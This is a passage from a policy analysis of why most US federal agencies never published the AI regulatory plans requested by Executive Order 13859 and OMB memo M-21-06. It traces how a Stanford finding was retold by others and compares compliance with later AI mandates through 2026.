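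These are all the government's own systems. They belong in an AI use case inventory, the other missing document that Winters wrote about. Even if every agency had filed its AI plan, the plans need not have mentioned any of these systems. Without the plans, the public lacked information about regulators. For instance, if an algorithm rejected someone's loan application, that person could not look up which agencies believed they had authority over the lender's software.

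Publication would not have guaranteed much detail, since four of the five published plans listed no statutes. But if the 16 agencies that told GAO they had no authority over AI had all posted even that answer in 2021, outsiders would have had it two years earlier. EPIC's argument is therefore stronger than the one about capacity, because it doesn't depend on why the agencies didn't publish plans.

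### Other explanations for the silence

Agencies may have seen little point in completing a departing president's assignment. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that officials may make less effort on a policy they don't expect to last. This explanation fits M-21-06, which OMB issued after Trump lost the election, better than it fits the order, which was then almost two years old.

The Biden administration also had other priorities. In *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a 2023 paper from the think tank Brookings, Alex Engler writes that the administration did not take the order further. It turned instead to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. The Department of Transportation still submitted its plan under Biden.

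Agencies also faced no penalty for not filing. Lawrence and colleagues cite research by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who found that agencies publish their guidance inconsistently and argued that a legal requirement without consequences will not make them more consistent. Transportation's plan reached OMB four months after GAO publicly named the department. The plan was already under review when GAO did so, so GAO may only have sped it up.

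Many agencies may not have filed plans because they thought they had nothing to report. GAO's evidence favours this explanation for most of the agencies it audited. It also supports the Stanford researchers' complaint about vague instructions, because four agencies were unsure whether OSTP had designated them.

Of the four agencies that were required to write a plan but had not, only Interior blamed a lack of resources, so these cases give only limited support to the argument that agencies lacked capacity.

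GAO's evidence has limits. The auditors began in 2022, so they heard the explanations agencies gave after the deadline, not what officials had thought in May 2021. Agencies also had a reason to say they had no authority, since that answer excused them from the whole task. The explanations overlap too, because an agency without AI expertise may be less likely to notice that its existing powers cover AI.

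### How the finding spread

Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, presented the 88 percent figure to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 16 May 2023, five months after it was published. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*, Ho (2023) cited it as evidence of a "critical gap in leadership, strategic planning, and capacity". Ho asked the committee to support chief AI officers, new routes into government for technical staff, better purchasing, and investment in data and computing, but did not recommend completing the missing plans.

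Engler wanted agencies to complete the plans. The Brookings paper recommends that the United States carry them out and use them to design an AI strategy, with the aim of aligning more closely with the European Union. Engler considered "five of 41" a generous count because only HHS had been thorough.

*Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues, 2024) went further, proposing a presidential memorandum that would tell agencies to complete the list of legal powers first requested by M-21-06 and explain how they would use those powers on private-sector AI. The memorandum would encourage but not require independent agencies to take part. Shaw and colleagues wrote the paper for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and its partner Governing for Impact.

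The Center for American Progress noted in the report's introduction that nobody had comprehensively surveyed the government's existing powers over AI, so the two groups did some of the work themselves. Their report suggests which of these powers agencies could use, though Shaw and colleagues stress that each idea needs further vetting. The report was published in June 2024, six months after GAO's audit, but its White House chapter says agencies "generally failed to comply" and doesn't account for those that had reported no authority.

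In the House, the argument became more partisan. At a hearing on 6 December 2023, Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a technology subcommittee, said Ho had written about "the failure of this Administration to timely implement AI-related mandates". Ho's reply was more neutral: agencies had "inconsistently applied" two earlier orders, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024). Neither mentioned the 88 percent figure in that exchange. The missing agency AI plans can't be blamed on one administration alone, because the Trump White House issued the instructions 15 months late and the agencies missed the deadline under Biden.

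*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, January 2025) used the finding as the baseline for measuring later progress. It was the second Stanford study to report the finding, and was written with the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Ho co-authored this study too.

These retellings all lose something from the original, which counted published plans at 41 agencies that were "likely" to be covered.

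| Retelling | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, May 2023 | 88 percent of agencies "failed to submit AI Plans" | Drops "likely" and treats an unpublished plan as one that OMB never received |
| Brookings, 2023 | "five of 41 major agencies" | Makes the researchers' own list sound like a recognised group |
| Shaw and colleagues, June 2024 | Agencies "generally failed to comply", except HHS | Assumes that agencies in general owed a plan |
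| Wang and colleagues, January 2025 | "5 of the 40 'implementing agencies'" | Changes 41 to 40 and gives every agency an official status that many lacked |

The last is the most misleading. OSTP had not designated the EPA or USAID as implementing agencies, so at least two of the "5" did not belong in the group.

The number 41 can also cause confusion. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that 41 agencies listed their own uses of AI in 2025, with more than 3,600 uses in all. That count is unrelated to the Stanford list.

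### Later mandates as a test

The large agencies did much better with AI paperwork in 2024 than they had with the earlier plans. This suggests that a lack of staff and expertise was not why agencies failed to publish those plans.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish either a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use AI. Wang and colleagues used public information up to 20 October 2024, a few weeks after the plans were due, to check 266 agencies' compliance. They also interviewed some of the officers and read agencies' budget requests.

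All 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had posted a compliance plan, 19 of them on time. Six of the 11 other large agencies had also posted one, counting statements of no AI use. Wang and colleagues contrast the combined rate, 30 of 35 agencies or 86 percent, with 12 percent for the earlier plans.

The contrast overstates the improvement, because the 86 percent covers only large agencies. Of the other 231 agencies in the study, 25 (11 percent) had posted a plan or statement. A fairer comparison, limited to the 19 agencies on the original Stanford list that come under the Chief Financial Officers Act, still shows a large improvement. Five of them had posted an agency AI plan 18 months after the earlier deadline, while all 19 posted a compliance plan within weeks of the later one.

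The result supports the first and third of the Stanford recommendations more than the second. OMB had told agencies what to do if they did not use AI, and each was supposed to have a named official in charge. Staffing had not been transformed, since 89 percent of the publicly named AI officers already had another senior job and only one agency had recruited its officer from outside government. Agencies that asked Congress for money to run these offices requested $270,000 on average, excluding the Defense Department's much larger request. ChatGPT had also appeared since the first deadline, so AI was harder for senior officials to ignore.

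A shortage of expertise may still affect what agencies write. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 28 identified barriers to using AI responsibly, and resources and skills were among the most common. In EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) found plans from 31 of 50 agencies and thought many merely repeated OMB's requirements. Asked about barriers to responsible use, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it planned to set up a working group to identify them.

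The improvement did not last. M-25-21 required new compliance plans and, for the first time, AI strategies by 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) counted about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. Its reporters found neither document for nine of the 24 large agencies, all of which had posted plans in 2024. Two more, Agriculture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had posted only strategies, which leaves about 13 of the 24 with a plan.

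A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department mentioned it to FedScoop. Justice and Defense said they would post documents later, so some of the missing documents were probably just late. Even so, the drop shows that agencies that complied once may not comply the next time.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. It assigned specific tasks to specific agencies, so it was clear who had to act. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported on 24 April that three tasks due on 11 March were unfinished or unannounced. The Federal Trade Commission had to issue guidance on how consumer protection law applies to AI models. The Commerce Department had to review state AI laws and issue rules linking broadband money to those laws. The White House said more progress would follow, and the commission said its statement would come "very soon".

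These delays suggest that vagueness alone does not explain the 2021 failure. The instructions were clear and the president who gave them was still in office, but the work was late. Axios noted that the tasks were hard and the timetable short, since agencies had to produce new policies that could survive in court. That was a much bigger job than filling in OMB's two-page template.

None of the later mandates repeats the 2021 request, as the next table shows.

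| Instruction | What agencies had to produce | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-06 (2020) | Agency AI plan | Regulation of private-sector AI | 5 of 41 posted by November 2022 |
| M-24-10 (2024) | Compliance plan or statement of no AI use | Government's own AI | 30 of 35 large agencies posted by October 2024 |
| M-25-21 (2025) | Compliance plan and AI strategy | Government's own AI | About 20 plans and 14 strategies found in late 2025 |
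| December 2025 order | Guidance, a legal review and funding rules | State AI laws | Three tasks overdue in April 2026 |

An agency can describe how it manages its own chatbots without consulting companies or deciding how far its legal powers extend. Good compliance in 2024 therefore shows that large agencies can publish a document when the White House pushes them, but not that they could have answered the harder questions in M-21-06.

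### Whether the order and memorandum still apply

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*, but left his own 2019 order, Executive Order 13859, in place. In a 2025 report listing AI requirements for agencies through July 2025, GAO included Executive Order 13859 among six orders that contained such requirements. OMB was still referring agencies to M-21-06 in April 2025.

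This is good evidence that both documents were in force in mid-2025. It does not show whether they still are in late 2026, although an executive order of this kind normally stands until a president revokes or replaces it. Unless that has happened, any agency that was required to file a plan in 2021 and never did is still required to file one.

### Why the information matters

The United States has no single AI regulator. Engler describes a system in which existing agencies adapt older powers, each in its own field:

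- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about an AI product.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can enforce discrimination law when employers use AI to hire.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to explain why an AI system refused someone credit.

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses and sets requirements for them. In the United States, a legislator who wants to know whether a use of AI is already regulated must first find out which agency's powers cover it. Engler also found that no agency in any sector had the authority to enforce all the principles in the AI Bill of Rights or in Executive Order 13859. The plans could have shown Congress where those gaps in authority were, though not conclusively, because an agency can misjudge its own powers and a court can disagree with it.

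People who want less regulation need similar information. The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, directs OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. It also directs OMB to work with agencies to find such rules and revise or repeal them.

M-21-06 had asked for much the same thing in question 4 of its template, on regulatory barriers. The Action Plan's search is narrower in one respect, since it covers obstacles but does not ask each agency to list its powers over AI. If agencies had answered question 4 fully in 2021, the White House could have started from their lists.
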